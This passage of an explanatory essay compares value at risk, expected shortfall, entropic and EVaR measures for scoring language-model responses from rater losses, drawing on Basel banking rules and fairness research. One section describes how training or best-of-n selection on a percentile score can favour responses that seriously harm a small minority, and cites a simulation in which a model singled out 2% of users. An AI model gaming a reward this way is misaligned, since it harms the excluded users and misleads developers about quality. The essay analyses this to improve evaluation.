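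These matching levels do not hold for ratings, which cluster on a few points of a short scale. Suppose 99 raters give a response a loss of 1 and one gives it a 10. VaR at 99% is 1 and ES at 97.5% is 4.6. If two of the 100 raters give it a 10 instead, VaR rises to 10 but ES only to 8.2. A developer who wants to replace a percentile with an ES of similar strictness has to compare them on real ratings.

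### Faults that a new measure does not cure

The Committee listed several faults, including that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its percentile. Another was that banks estimated VaR from fairly recent prices. After a few calm years the estimates were low, so banks entered the crisis with too little capital. The estimates then rose during the crisis, when capital was hardest to raise.

ES has the same problem if it uses the same data. Suppose the standard deviation of a bank's losses is 1 in calm times and 4 in a crisis, and that losses are normal in both. With calm data, replacing VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% raises the figure from 2.33 to 2.34. Switching to crisis data then raises it to 9.35, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the data.

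The Committee therefore proposed, as a separate reform, that banks calibrate ES to the most severe 12 months in a history going back at least to 2005. Many banks hold newer products that have no price history from that period, so the proposal allowed an indirect calculation:

ES for capital = ES(reduced set, stress) × ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now)

A bank first picks a reduced set of risk factors, such as major interest rates and share indices, with enough history to cover the stress period. It calculates ES on those factors in the stress period, then multiplies the result by the ratio of today's full ES to today's reduced ES. For example, if the reduced ES is 30 in the stress period and 10 today, and the full ES today is 12, the capital figure is 30 × 12/10 = 36. The method assumes that the omitted factors would add about the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do now.

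A separate fault in the 1996 rules was the assumption that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days. In the crisis, markets for some products became illiquid, and banks had to hold those products for much longer while their value fell. The Committee proposed sorting risk factors into five groups, with assumed holding periods from ten days to a year. If price changes are independent from day to day, the typical loss over 250 trading days is five times the typical loss over ten. The Committee also found that VaR models had poorly captured both credit risk and the risk that a hedge stops tracking the position it is meant to protect.

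Ratings can have similar gaps, and switching from VaR to ES doesn't fill them. A panel with nobody in distress is like price data from a calm year. Ratings collected a minute after someone reads an answer have the same problem as the ten-day horizon, because they miss harm that appears weeks later.

### Where the change stands in December 2026

The Committee kept ES at 97.5% in the final standard, which it published in 2016 and revised in 2019. Countries have taken much longer to write the standard into their own rules, and large American banks still calculate VaR for their capital requirements.

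That may soon change. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarised three proposals, one of which would replace the VaR-based measure of market risk with one based on ES and introduce the different holding periods. The market risk rules would cover the largest banks and any others whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or is at least 10% of their assets. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, citing the Federal Reserve Board's meeting notice, that the Board will vote on final rules on 10 December. The final text may differ from the March proposal.

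The American delay is weak evidence about the merits of ES, because the measure is only one part of a larger package. A 2023 version of the package would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for affected bank holding companies, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the most systemically important banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A bank could object to increases of that size whichever tail measure it preferred.

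The EU and the UK have both written ES into their own versions of the standard but postponed applying it. Wilkes (2026) reports in *Made in Europe* that the EU is preparing a final revision, and that dealers want it to adopt most of the American framework. *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in September that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has struggled to follow the Federal Reserve's changes to the modelling rules. Market risk experts say that small differences in the American rules add up to a stronger incentive for banks to use their own models. That incentive affects how widely banks will calculate ES, since a bank that finds the modelling requirements too demanding can use a standardised method with weights set by regulators.

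### Optimising a model against a percentile

A developer who trains or selects a model on VaR creates an incentive much like the one in the 1996 rules. Suppose the model starts with response A, which has a loss of 2 for everyone. A change of style makes the answer slightly more pleasant for 95 of 100 people, whose loss falls to 1.9, and seriously harmful for the other five, whose loss rises to 10. VaR at 95% improves from 2 to 1.9, while the mean worsens from 2 to about 2.3 and ES worsens from 2 to 10. Training on VaR would therefore reinforce this change, even though training on the mean would discourage it.

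The incentive also affects which complaints the developer fixes. Response C has ten raters with a loss of 4, and its VaR is 4. If a revision lowers the loss to 1 for any five of them, VaR also falls to 1, and helping the other five brings no further reward. An optimiser will tend to help the five who are easiest to please. The remaining five are likely to have the most unusual needs, and their losses could rise to 10 without affecting the score.

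VaR discourages widespread harm. A response that badly serves 20% of raters gets a poor VaR at 95%, and training on that score would push the model to reduce the harmed share to 5%, but no further. A percentile target may therefore appear to work well at first, because the number of unhappy raters falls.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes a response like A 95% of the time and a response like B the other 5%, and a system generates several candidates and returns the one with the lowest VaR. The system returns B whenever at least one candidate is like B, so users get B 5% of the time with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64, even though the model has not changed and has no goals concerning the score. A system that selected on ES would return A whenever at least one candidate was like A, which with 16 candidates is practically always.

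### How far the comparison with banks holds

A bank's traders know the rule and can search for positions that exploit it. A language model in training usually has no information about how the developer calculates its reward, but its behaviour can still come to exploit the rule, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for the high score. Training can only reinforce harmful behaviour that appears among the model's responses, however. If every response that pleases the majority also serves the minority well, VaR does no damage. The danger is greater where people want incompatible things from the same answer, or where the model can tell users apart. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model singled out 2% of users, who would all fit within the 5% that a 95% VaR leaves out.

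A developer who uses VaR only to describe a finished model has much less to worry about. The score may still hide a badly served minority, but the model has not adapted to the score. This difference shrinks if the developer repeatedly compares versions and releases the one with the best VaR, because doing so also selects for a good score, though among fewer candidates and more slowly.

The two cases also differ in who bears the harm, and in this respect the comparison probably understates the problem. A bank that takes on too much tail risk can fail, so its owners have some reason to hold back even when the rules don't require it. When a chatbot harms 4% of its users, the harm falls mostly on them rather than on the developer. Lawsuits and bad publicity give the developer some reason to care, but the training process responds only to the reward.

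The endogenous risk that worried Daníelsson and colleagues takes another form with ratings, because people who are badly served can stop using the product. One unhappy user does not force others to sell anything, so there is no equivalent of a market crash. But if response B's four unhappy raters leave, everyone on the next panel will give it a loss of 1, and its VaR, ES and mean will all look excellent. The developer would have to follow up with the people who left to learn why the scores improved.

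Developers have one advantage over banks, which often have no data on the disaster that would ruin them because it has not happened yet. Response B's four losses of 10 are already in the data, in rows 97 to 100 of the sorted spreadsheet. Even a developer who reports only a percentile can read the comments in those rows and ask the four people what went wrong.

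## Scoring by the average of the worst-served share

Unlike VaR, expected shortfall (ES) responds to the size of every loss in the tail.

### Computing ES from sorted ratings

With n raters, ES is the average of the n × (1 − α) highest losses. That number may not be whole. With 30 raters and α = 95%, it is 1.5, so the worst loss counts fully and the second worst counts half. If those two losses are 10 and 4, ES is (10 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 8.

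On a short rating scale, many raters give the same number, so the edge of the tail often falls inside a group of equal losses. Response C has ten raters with a loss of 4, but its tail at 95% can include only five of them. The average is the same whichever five we include.

Errors arise when a program defines the tail by a cut-off value instead of a headcount. Response B's VaR at 95% is 1, and all 100 raters have a loss of at least 1, so averaging every loss at or above VaR gives the ordinary mean, 1.36. Averaging only the losses above VaR gives 10. The correct figure is 8.2, because the worst-served 5% consists of the four unhappy raters and one contented one. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) defines the tail this way, including only as much of the group at the cut-off as is needed to fill the tail.

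Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give a correction for programs that already average every loss at or above VaR. If m is that average and s is the share of raters it includes, then

ES(α) = m + (m − VaR(α)) × (s/(1 − α) − 1)

For response B, m is 1.36 and s is 1, so ES is 1.36 + 0.36 × 19 = 8.2.

Sorting is fast enough for any single panel, but it can become a bottleneck in reinforcement learning, where a program may have to compute ES over a very large set of values at every step. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids the full sort. It picks a value at random, separates the smaller values from the larger ones, and continues only with the part that contains the percentile. On large problems it can be about ten times as fast as sorting.

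### Finding ES by minimising

Training a model on ES is awkward if we define ES by sorting, because the people in the tail change as the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that doesn't require anyone to identify the tail first:

ES(α) = the minimum over c of [c + 1/(1 − α) × mean of max(0, L − c)]

Here c is a trial cut-off, and max(0, L − c) is the amount by which a rater's loss exceeds c, or zero if the loss doesn't exceed c. At a level of 95%, the multiplier 1/(1 − α) is 20. The table gives the value of the expression in brackets for several trial cut-offs.

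| Trial cut-off c | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 26 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The lowest values are 8.2 for B and 4 for C, which are their ES scores. They occur at cut-offs of 1 and 4, which are their VaRs.

To see why, suppose we raise c slightly. The first term rises by the same amount, and the second falls by 20 times that amount, multiplied by the share of raters whose losses are above c. The total therefore falls as long as more than 5% of raters have losses above c, which holds until c reaches the 95th percentile. At that point c equals VaR and the second term equals the average excess over VaR within the tail, so the total is ES.

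A developer can therefore adjust the model and c at the same time. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint search leads to the same lowest ES as using the original definition. They also showed that if each loss is a convex function of whatever the developer adjusts, meaning roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped, the joint problem is convex too and has no false minima. A search for the lowest VaR has no such guarantee and can get stuck at a poor solution. Their first paper assumed that losses vary continuously. A later one, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to losses that take separate values, as ratings do.

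A language model's losses are not convex in its parameters, so training on ES can still end in a poor solution. But for any fixed c, the expression is an ordinary average over raters, which standard training methods are built to reduce. Raters with losses below c don't affect the model's next adjustment. Ranking finished responses, such as A, B and C, doesn't require the formula, because one can sort each response's losses and average the worst share directly.

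### The worst average that limited reweighting can produce

ES is also the highest weighted average that anyone could get by changing how much each rater counts, within a limit. The weights must add up to 1, and no rater may have more than 1/(1 − α) times their normal share:

ES(α) = the maximum of Σ wᵢ × Lᵢ, with each wᵢ between 0 and 1/(n × (1 − α))

At 95%, the limit on each rater's weight is 20 times the normal share. With 100 raters the normal share is 0.01, so no rater can have a weight above 0.2. To make response B look as bad as possible, we give 0.2 to each of the four unhappy raters and the remaining 0.2 to a contented one. The result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. If the limit is one normal share, the result is the mean, and if there is no limit, it is the single worst loss. Rockafellar notes that VaR has no equivalent form.

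This form is useful when a panel doesn't match the people who will use the product. Suppose response B answers the question about insulin, and its four unhappy raters are the panel's only diabetics. If diabetics make up 80% of the people who ask the question, their share is 20 times what it was on the panel, and the average loss among real users is 8.2, equal to the ES. If their share is smaller, the average is lower. If everyone who asks is diabetic, the average is 10, which exceeds the ES at 95%.

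### ES as a welfare rule

The reweighting form also shows that ES limits the average loss of any large enough group. If ES at 95% is 4, then no group that makes up at least 5% of the panel has an average loss above 4. This holds however we choose the group's members, even if they don't share an age, a religion or anything else that the developer recorded.

Researchers in machine learning use ES for this reason. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon (2019) with proposing it as a measure of fairness. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, connect it to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours arrangements that do the most for the worst-off group. Rawls's principle doesn't specify how large that group is, but a developer who uses ES sets its size by choosing the level.

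The same idea appears in research on where to put public facilities. Planners can minimise the average distance people travel, which is efficient but may leave a few villages very far away, or minimise the longest distance, which is fairer to the most remote household but may inconvenience everyone else. *Conditional median* describes a rule between the two that minimises the average distance for a chosen share of the people furthest away, which is ES with distance as the loss.

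Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate the average loss for people with given attributes, such as age and race, then take the ES of those estimates instead of individual losses. In their example, a model predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone, so an audit that checked age and race separately would miss some of the worst-served patients.

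Like the averages of named groups, these estimates are less noisy than individual ratings but can miss badly served people who share no recorded attribute.

### Choosing the level

The choice of level can change which response wins. The next table gives ES for tails of different widths in the running example.

| Raters in the tail | Level | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2 | 10 | 4 | A |
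| 5 | 95% | 2 | 8.2 | 4 | A |
| 10 | 90% | 2 | 4.6 | 4 | A |
| 20 | 80% | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | A |
| 30 | 70% | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | A and C tie |
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 1.72 | 1.6 | C |
| 100 | 0% (the mean) | 2 | 1.36 | 1.3 | C |

Response A scores higher than C when the tail is narrower than the worst 30 raters, and C scores higher when it is wider. At 30, the two tie. C's tail then contains its ten unhappy raters, who are each two points worse off than they would be with A, and 20 contented raters, who are each one point better off, so the 20 points lost equal the 20 gained. Widening the tail further adds more people who prefer C.

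B ranks below C at every level. A developer choosing among these three responses only has to decide whether the tail should be wider or narrower than 30%, not whether to use 95% or 90%. It is worth checking whether real rankings are this stable before debating the exact level.

Where the level matters, the best justification is probably the size of the smallest group the developer is prepared to protect. The 97.5% level in the banking rules doesn't help, since regulators picked it to match their old VaR. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using a real group as a guide. To protect patients over 50 of every race in the warfarin data, they find the smallest such group, which is 5% of the patients, and set the tail to 5%. The score then also covers every other group at least that large.

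Smaller groups get a weaker promise. Response B has an ES of 8.2 at 95%, but its four unhappy raters average 10.

Li, Namkoong and Xia also offer a method for developers who can't settle on a group size. The developer sets the highest acceptable average loss and finds the smallest group size at which ES stays within it. If the limit is 4, responses A and C pass for groups of any size, while B passes only for groups of 12 or more. If the limit is 3, A still passes for groups of any size, but C needs groups of at least 15 and B needs at least 18. The developer still has to make an arbitrary choice, now of the limit instead of the level, but people may find it easier to choose an acceptable loss than a percentile.

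### What ES leaves out

Suppose all 100 raters give response D a loss of 4. Its ES at 95% is 4, the same as C's, even though C gives 90 people a loss of only 1 and nobody a loss above 4. The two scores match because ES at 95% averages only the worst 5% of losses, and those 90 people fall outside C's worst 5%.

*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) raises this problem for models trained on ES. Because people below the cut-off don't affect the score, training can produce a model that serves them worse than it needs to, without helping anyone in the tail. Their losses are still limited, because nobody outside the tail can have a loss above VaR, and VaR is never higher than ES. If a response has an ES of 2, for example, nobody outside the tail has a loss above 2. The problem is more serious when even the best available response has a high ES, as with some questions about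 grief or politics.

With safe-or-unsafe labels, ES at 95% reaches its maximum once 5% of raters label a response unsafe. ES also doesn't depend on how harm is distributed within the tail. In a panel of 40 raters, the tail at 95% is two people, and ES is 5 whether their losses are 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. That is reasonable if a 10 is exactly twice as bad as a 5, but most people would object if a 5 means a confusing answer and a 10 means advice that put someone in hospital.

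### Adding the mean, or rising weights

The simplest repair is to combine ES with the mean:

Score = (1 − w) × mean + w × ES(α)

With w at 0.5 and a level of 95%, A scores 2, C scores 2.65, D scores 4 and B scores 4.78. C now ranks ahead of D because raters outside the tail also count. Each of them has half their normal weight, and each rater inside the tail has 10.5 times their normal weight. On safe-or-unsafe labels, the combined score is 0.525 if 5% of raters object and 0.75 if 50% do, whereas ES alone is 1 in both cases.

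The developer has to choose w as well as the level. C overtakes A once w falls below about 0.26, so this choice can matter as much as the choice of tail. The combination also does not solve the 40-rater problem, because the mean is 0.25 and ES is 5 in both cases.

Separating those two cases requires weights that keep rising inside the tail. Spectral measures allow this. A spectral measure is a weighted average of the sorted losses in which a worse loss never has a smaller weight than a better one. If L(1) is the lowest loss and L(n) the highest, then

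Score = Σ [ψ(i/n) − ψ((i − 1)/n)] × L(i)

The function ψ (psi) gives the total weight on the best-served share u of raters, and it rises from 0 to 1 as u does. For the mean, ψ(u) is u. For ES, ψ(u) stays at 0 until u reaches α and then rises in a straight line.

The spectral measure with ψ(u) = u²⁰ is easy to interpret because it equals the expected worst loss among 20 raters drawn at random with replacement. For response B, the chance that all 20 draws are contented raters is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, so its score is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 10, or about 6.0. For response C, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so its score is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 4, or about 3.6. D still scores 4, so C ranks better than D. In the panel of 40, one loss of 10 now scores about 4.0 and two losses of 5 score about 3.2.

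Rockafellar shows that averaging ES over several levels, or over a continuous range of them, also produces a spectral measure. A mixture of a few levels is still easy to optimise because each level adds only one more trial cut-off to the minimisation formula. Fleszar and Ogryczak use the same construction in transport planning to express different preferences about how to distribute a burden across a population.

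Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply weighted averages of sorted losses to language model outputs that people have rated. They allow any set of weights, including putting all the weight on one percentile, which gives VaR, but describe ES as the most interpretable choice. Their tail consists of the prompts and responses with the highest losses. Each response's loss can be an average over annotators, so the tail may not reveal a minority of raters who were badly served.

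The mixture of mean and ES is easier to interpret than a spectral measure, which is a good reason to try it first. A developer can explain that half the score is the average rating and half is the average of the worst 5% of ratings. It is harder to explain why ψ should be u²⁰ and not u¹⁰, and with a small panel the scores from the two curves may differ by less than the sampling error.

### Whether the change was worth it for banks

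David Rowe, who writes about risk management, objected that replacing VaR with ES in the banking rules was a costly distraction. His objection has some merit, because using crisis data can raise the capital figure far more than changing the measure does, and the two measures are nearly equal when losses are normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that, when losses are normally distributed and a required return limits the choice of portfolio, the same portfolio has the lowest ES and the lowest VaR. ES is also harder to check against later outcomes, but Emmer and colleagues still concluded that it was a good measure.

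The Basel Committee made the change mainly to capture tail risk, but it also wanted a simpler framework. It thought that using two VaRs, as Basel 2.5 did, might be unnecessary duplication, and a single stressed ES would replace them.

A single stressed VaR would have been just as simple, so simplicity is a weak argument for ES. Incentives are a stronger one. A bank can improve its VaR by selling more insurance against very rare disasters, and better data would not stop it. Rowe's objection is persuasive for a bank with ordinary risks, but much less so for one that can look for trades whose losses fall just beyond the percentile.

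The objection about effort barely applies to ratings, because a developer who already has the sorted losses can replace VaR with ES by changing one line of a spreadsheet. But the choice could still distract a team, which could spend weeks comparing levels and weights while its panel includes nobody from the group that the product harms.

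## Scoring with exponential weight on severe dissatisfaction

ES gives equal weight to everyone in the tail and none to anyone else. The entropic measure instead uses weights that keep rising with the loss:

Ent(θ) = (1/θ) × log(mean of exp(θ × L))

Each extra point of loss multiplies a rater's weight by exp(θ). At θ = 1, a rater with a loss of 10 therefore has about 8,100 times the weight of a rater with a loss of 1, but at θ = 0.1 only about 2.5 times.

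### From the mean to the worst loss

Response A scores 2 at every θ because all its raters have the same loss. The scores of B and C rise with θ.

| θ | B | C | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the mean) | 1.36 | 1.30 | C |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 1.34 | C |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 1.42 | C |
| 0.5 | 4.03 | 1.60 | C |
| 1 | 6.78 | 2.07 | A |
| 2 | 8.39 | 2.86 | A |
| 5 | 9.36 | 3.54 | A |
| Without limit (the worst loss) | 10 | 4 | A |

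A overtakes B at a θ of about 0.22 and C at about 0.93.

When θ is small, exp(θ × L) is close to 1 + θ × L. Averaging this over the raters, taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives back the mean. If we keep one more term of the expansion, we get

Ent(θ) ≈ mean + (θ/2) × variance

The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.11 for response B. At θ = 0.1 the approximation gives B a score of 1.52, close to the true 1.57. At θ = 1 it gives B 2.92 instead of 6.78, and it gives C 1.71, which would wrongly put C ahead of A.

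The variance also doesn't distinguish a few very unhappy raters from a few very happy ones. If we reverse response B, so that 96 people have a loss of 10 and four have a loss of 1, the variance stays at 3.11. But at θ = 1, B scores 5.42 above its mean, and the reversed response scores only 0.32 above its mean.

When θ is large, the score depends mostly on the worst losses. If M is the worst loss and a share s of raters have it, the score lies between M − log(1/s)/θ and M. For B at θ = 1, the lower limit is 10 − log(25), or 6.78, which matches its score to two decimal places. The score depends on the share of harmed people only through a logarithm, so helping half of them improves it only slightly. B would score 6.09 with two harmed raters instead of four, and 5.41 with one. Its ES at 95% would fall much faster, from 8.2 to 4.6 and then 2.8.

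### The worst average, minus a penalty

ES is the worst average that anyone can produce by reweighting the raters under a fixed limit. The entropic measure has a similar form, but it replaces the limit with a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal:

Ent(θ) = the maximum over w of [Σ wᵢ × Lᵢ − (1/θ) × KL(w)]

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. KL(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

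KL(w) = Σ wᵢ × log(n × wᵢ)

The divergence is zero when each of the n raters has a weight of 1/n, and it reaches log(n) when one rater has all the weight. It is also called relative entropy, and *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) traces the name "entropic" to this form.

To see why the two formulas agree, let vᵢ be rater i's share of the total when we add up exp(θ × L) over all raters. Taking the logarithm of vᵢ and rearranging gives

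Lᵢ = Ent(θ) + (1/θ) × log(n × vᵢ)

If we substitute this into the square brackets above, they become

Ent(θ) − (1/θ) × Σ wᵢ × log(wᵢ/vᵢ)

The sum is the divergence of w from v, which is never negative and is zero only when w = v. The maximum is therefore Ent(θ), and the weights v give it.

| At θ = 1 | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied raters, as a share of the panel | 4% | 10% |
| Their share of the weight | 99.7% | 69% |
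| Reweighted average loss | 9.97 | 3.07 |
| Penalty | 3.19 | 1.00 |
| Score | 6.78 | 2.07 |

Each of B's four harmed raters has about 25 times the normal weight, which is more than the maximum of 20 times under ES at 95%. At θ = 0.1, the four together have only 9.3% of the total weight.

Ent(θ) also limits the average loss for users whose mix of people differs from the panel's. Their average loss is at most Ent(θ) plus 1/θ times the divergence between the two mixes. In the insulin example, where diabetics are 4% of the panel but 80% of the people who ask, the divergence is 2.08. At θ = 1, the limit is 8.87 and the true average loss is 8.2.

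### Risk aversion and inequality aversion

Economists often assume that people choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. If a person's utility from a loss L is −exp(θ × L), then Ent(θ) is the certain loss they would find as bad as the gamble. Zou and colleagues, whose DARC method selects responses with the entropic measure, point out this connection between the measure and expected utility. This kind of utility has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the person's choices stay the same if every outcome becomes worse by the same amount. A person with θ = 1 would rather accept a certain loss of 6 than an equal chance of being any of response B's 100 raters.

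The same formula can describe inequality without any gamble. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, use it to decide where to put supermarkets and polling places. Their measure, the Kolm–Pollak equally-distributed equivalent, is the distance that, if everyone had to travel it, would leave society as well off as the actual distances do. By this reading, response B at θ = 1 is as bad as a response that gives all 100 people a loss of 6.78. A team that finds this absurd would need a smaller θ.

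Every rater's loss affects the score under this rule. If each of 90 raters has the same loss under two responses, the other ten alone determine which response ranks higher. ES lacks this property because the 90 raters' losses affect who is in the tail.

The same total loss also counts for more when one person bears it than when several people share it. In the panel of 40 raters, ES at 95% was the same for one loss of 10 as for two losses of 5. The entropic measure at θ = 1 is 6.3 for the single loss and 2.1 for the two smaller ones.

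Having no cut-off matters most for very small groups. Suppose a response has a loss of 10 for 0.07% of people, the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a loss of 1 for everyone else. Its ES at 95% is 1.13, so ES ranks it ahead of response A. The entropic measure at θ = 1 gives it 2.90 and ranks it behind A.

### How many mild harms equal a severe one

A severe loss to a few people can outweigh mild losses to many, but only up to some number of people. Suppose a change to response A raises one person's loss from 2 to 4, or from 2 to 10. The table shows how many other people's losses would have to fall from 2 to 1 to leave the score unchanged.

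| θ | To offset a rise from 2 to 4 | To offset a rise from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the mean) | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 136 |
| 1 | 10 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 62 | about 10 million |

These numbers explain the crossing points. Replacing A with C helps nine people for each one it hurts, which is exactly the exchange rate at θ = 0.93. Replacing A with B helps 24 for each one it hurts, which matches a θ of about 0.22.

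The table also shows the measure's main weakness: θ alone sets the exchange rate for every level of harm. A developer might choose θ = 1 because ten to one seems reasonable for a rise from 2 to 4, but that choice also sets the rate at 4,700 to one for a rise from 2 to 10. Lowering the severe case to about 100 to one requires a θ of about 0.45, which gives only four to one for the moderate case. If neither pair of rates is acceptable, the developer has to change how the scale assigns points to harms or use another measure.

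### The same θ on a different scale

θ has to change when the rating unit changes, or a different response can win. If a developer switches from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale but leaves θ at 0.1, A scores 20, C scores 20.7 and B scores 67.8. A now ranks first instead of C, although people's opinions are the same.

This problem is easy to miss with reward models, whose scores have no natural unit. Retraining a reward model can stretch its scores, which changes the effective θ.

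Zou and colleagues make reward models with different scales comparable by rescaling the scores for each prompt. They subtract the average over all candidate responses and divide by the standard deviation. The effect of a given θ then depends on which candidates are present. If we pool the ratings of A, B and C, the standard deviation is about 1.19, so a θ of 1 after rescaling equals 0.84 on the original scale, and C ranks first. If we remove B, which ranks last at both settings, the standard deviation falls to 0.73, so a θ of 1 equals 1.38 on the original scale, and A ranks first.

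Horton and colleagues use a different correction. They choose an aversion level ε, typically between 0.5 and 2, and convert it:

θ = ε × (mean of L) / (mean of L²)

The factor is 0.41 for the pooled ratings of A, B and C, so the typical range of ε gives a θ between 0.20 and 0.81. C ranks first for every θ in that range.

The factor has to be the same for every response in a comparison. If we compute it separately for each response, it is 0.52 for C but only 0.27 for B, so the response with the most severe losses gets the θ that penalizes them least. In an example by Horton and colleagues, two groups of four people travel an average distance of 100. In the first group, two people travel 200 and two travel nothing. In the second, one person travels 400 and the rest travel nothing. With separate factors and an ε of 1, the groups score 124 and 143. Using the first group's factor for both raises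 the second score to 191.

### Setting θ

Since θ expresses a value judgement, one way to set it is to ask people about trade-offs. The exchange rates above can be turned into questions, such as how many people would have to get a slightly better answer to justify one person getting a seriously harmful one. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, instead ask how much one person could justifiably lose, starting from equality, so that another could gain without limit. Under the Kolm–Pollak rule the answer is log(2)/θ, or log(3)/θ if two others gain.

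By the same argument, a share s of raters can lose at most log(1/s)/θ for the benefit of everyone else. For a group of 4%, the limit is 3.22/θ. If a developer sets that limit at five points, θ is 0.64 and C ranks first. If the limit is three points, θ is 1.07 and A ranks first.

The wording of the question probably affects the answer. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect their question to produce more aversion to inequality than the usual one, which asks how much waste people would accept in a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. They also criticise the Kolm–Pollak rule because it permits the same sacrifice in points whether people are badly off or doing well.

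The choice of θ also depends on whether people think about themselves or about society. In the survey reported in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality across society than to risk in their own lives. A developer who sets θ by asking raters which gambles they would accept for themselves may therefore choose too small a value. Some participants would not accept any societal gamble that involved death, and no finite θ can represent that view.

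A second approach chooses θ by limiting how far the score may rise above the mean. If a developer thinks disagreement should add half a point to a response like C, θ is 0.73 and C ranks first, but if it should add a whole point, θ is 1.24 and A ranks first. Zou and colleagues also use such a limit to reject responses after choosing θ. By default they set it so that about a quarter of the candidates for each prompt pass, so some pass even when every candidate is divisive. The limit can't replace the score, because a response that gives everyone a loss of 10 has a score equal to its mean and would pass.

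Developers can also tune θ on held-out ratings. Zou and colleagues try a range of values on a development set and compare the average quality, disagreement and tail results. Choosing among them still requires a value judgement about how much average quality to give up for a better tail. Ordinary prompts may also reveal little about severe harm. In one of their datasets, five people rated each of five candidate answers from 0 to 10, and the variance of the most divisive candidate's ratings averaged 0.74 across prompts. By the small-θ approximation, a θ of 1 adds about 0.37 points to such an answer. The same setting adds 5.42 to response B, so a value that looks mild in tuning can dominate the ranking when a rare, severe harm appears.

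### Replacing θ with a level

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, lets a developer choose a level such as 95% instead of θ. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, define it as

EVaR(α) = the minimum over θ > 0 of [Ent(θ) + (1/θ) × log(1/(1 − α))]

The formula comes from an upper limit on the share of raters with large losses. For any θ, the share with a loss of at least x is at most exp(−θ × x) times the mean of exp(θ × L). If we set this limit to 5% and solve for x, we get the expression in brackets at a level of 95%. EVaR is the lowest value of that expression across all θ.

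EVaR is also the worst average across all reweightings whose divergence from equal weights is at most log(1/(1 − α)), which is about 3 at 95%. Every reweighting allowed under ES at the same level meets this condition, so EVaR is never lower than ES. At 95%, EVaR and ES are both 2 for response A and both 4 for response C, but for response B, EVaR is 9.74 and ES is 8.2.

The main gain is that the ranking no longer depends on the unit of the scale, because multiplying every loss by ten also multiplies every EVaR by ten. EVaR can also change when losses outside the tail change. Suppose that, of 100 raters, one has a loss of 10, nine have a loss of 4 and 90 have a loss of 1. If the losses of the 90 rise to 3, ES stays at 5.2 while EVaR rises from 8.07 to 8.41, both at 95%.

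That example also shows a drawback of EVaR, since a single very unhappy rater moves it much closer to the worst loss than it moves ES. The level is also harder to explain, because EVaR at 95% is not the average loss over any particular 5% of raters. And because the formula uses a different θ for each response, the relative weight of mild and severe harms is no longer fixed across responses.

Like ES, EVaR can give two responses the same score even when far more people are severely dissatisfied with one of them. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that when VaR equals the worst loss, EVaR must equal it too. Ten raters give response C the worst loss of 4, so its VaR and EVaR at 95% are both 4. Response D has the same EVaR, although all 100 raters give it a loss of 4. The ordinary entropic measure at θ = 1 distinguishes the two, with a score of 2.07 for C and 4 for D.

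## Checking the measures against the coherence axioms

Responses A, B and C show how each measure behaves in particular cases. A developer can also decide which general properties a score should have, then look for measures that have them. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) took this approach in finance. It defined the risk of a position as the least extra capital that would make it acceptable to a regulator, proposed four axioms for any such measure, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four.

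### The four axioms

In the table, ρ (rho) is the measure, L₁ and L₂ are the losses from two positions or two responses, and a and h are fixed numbers, with h not negative.

| Axiom | Formula | For a bank | For ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A portfolio that never loses more than another needs no more capital | A response that gives nobody a higher loss than another gets no worse a score |
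| Translation invariance | ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a | A certain extra loss of $1 million requires $1 million more capital | If everyone's loss rises by one point, so does the score |
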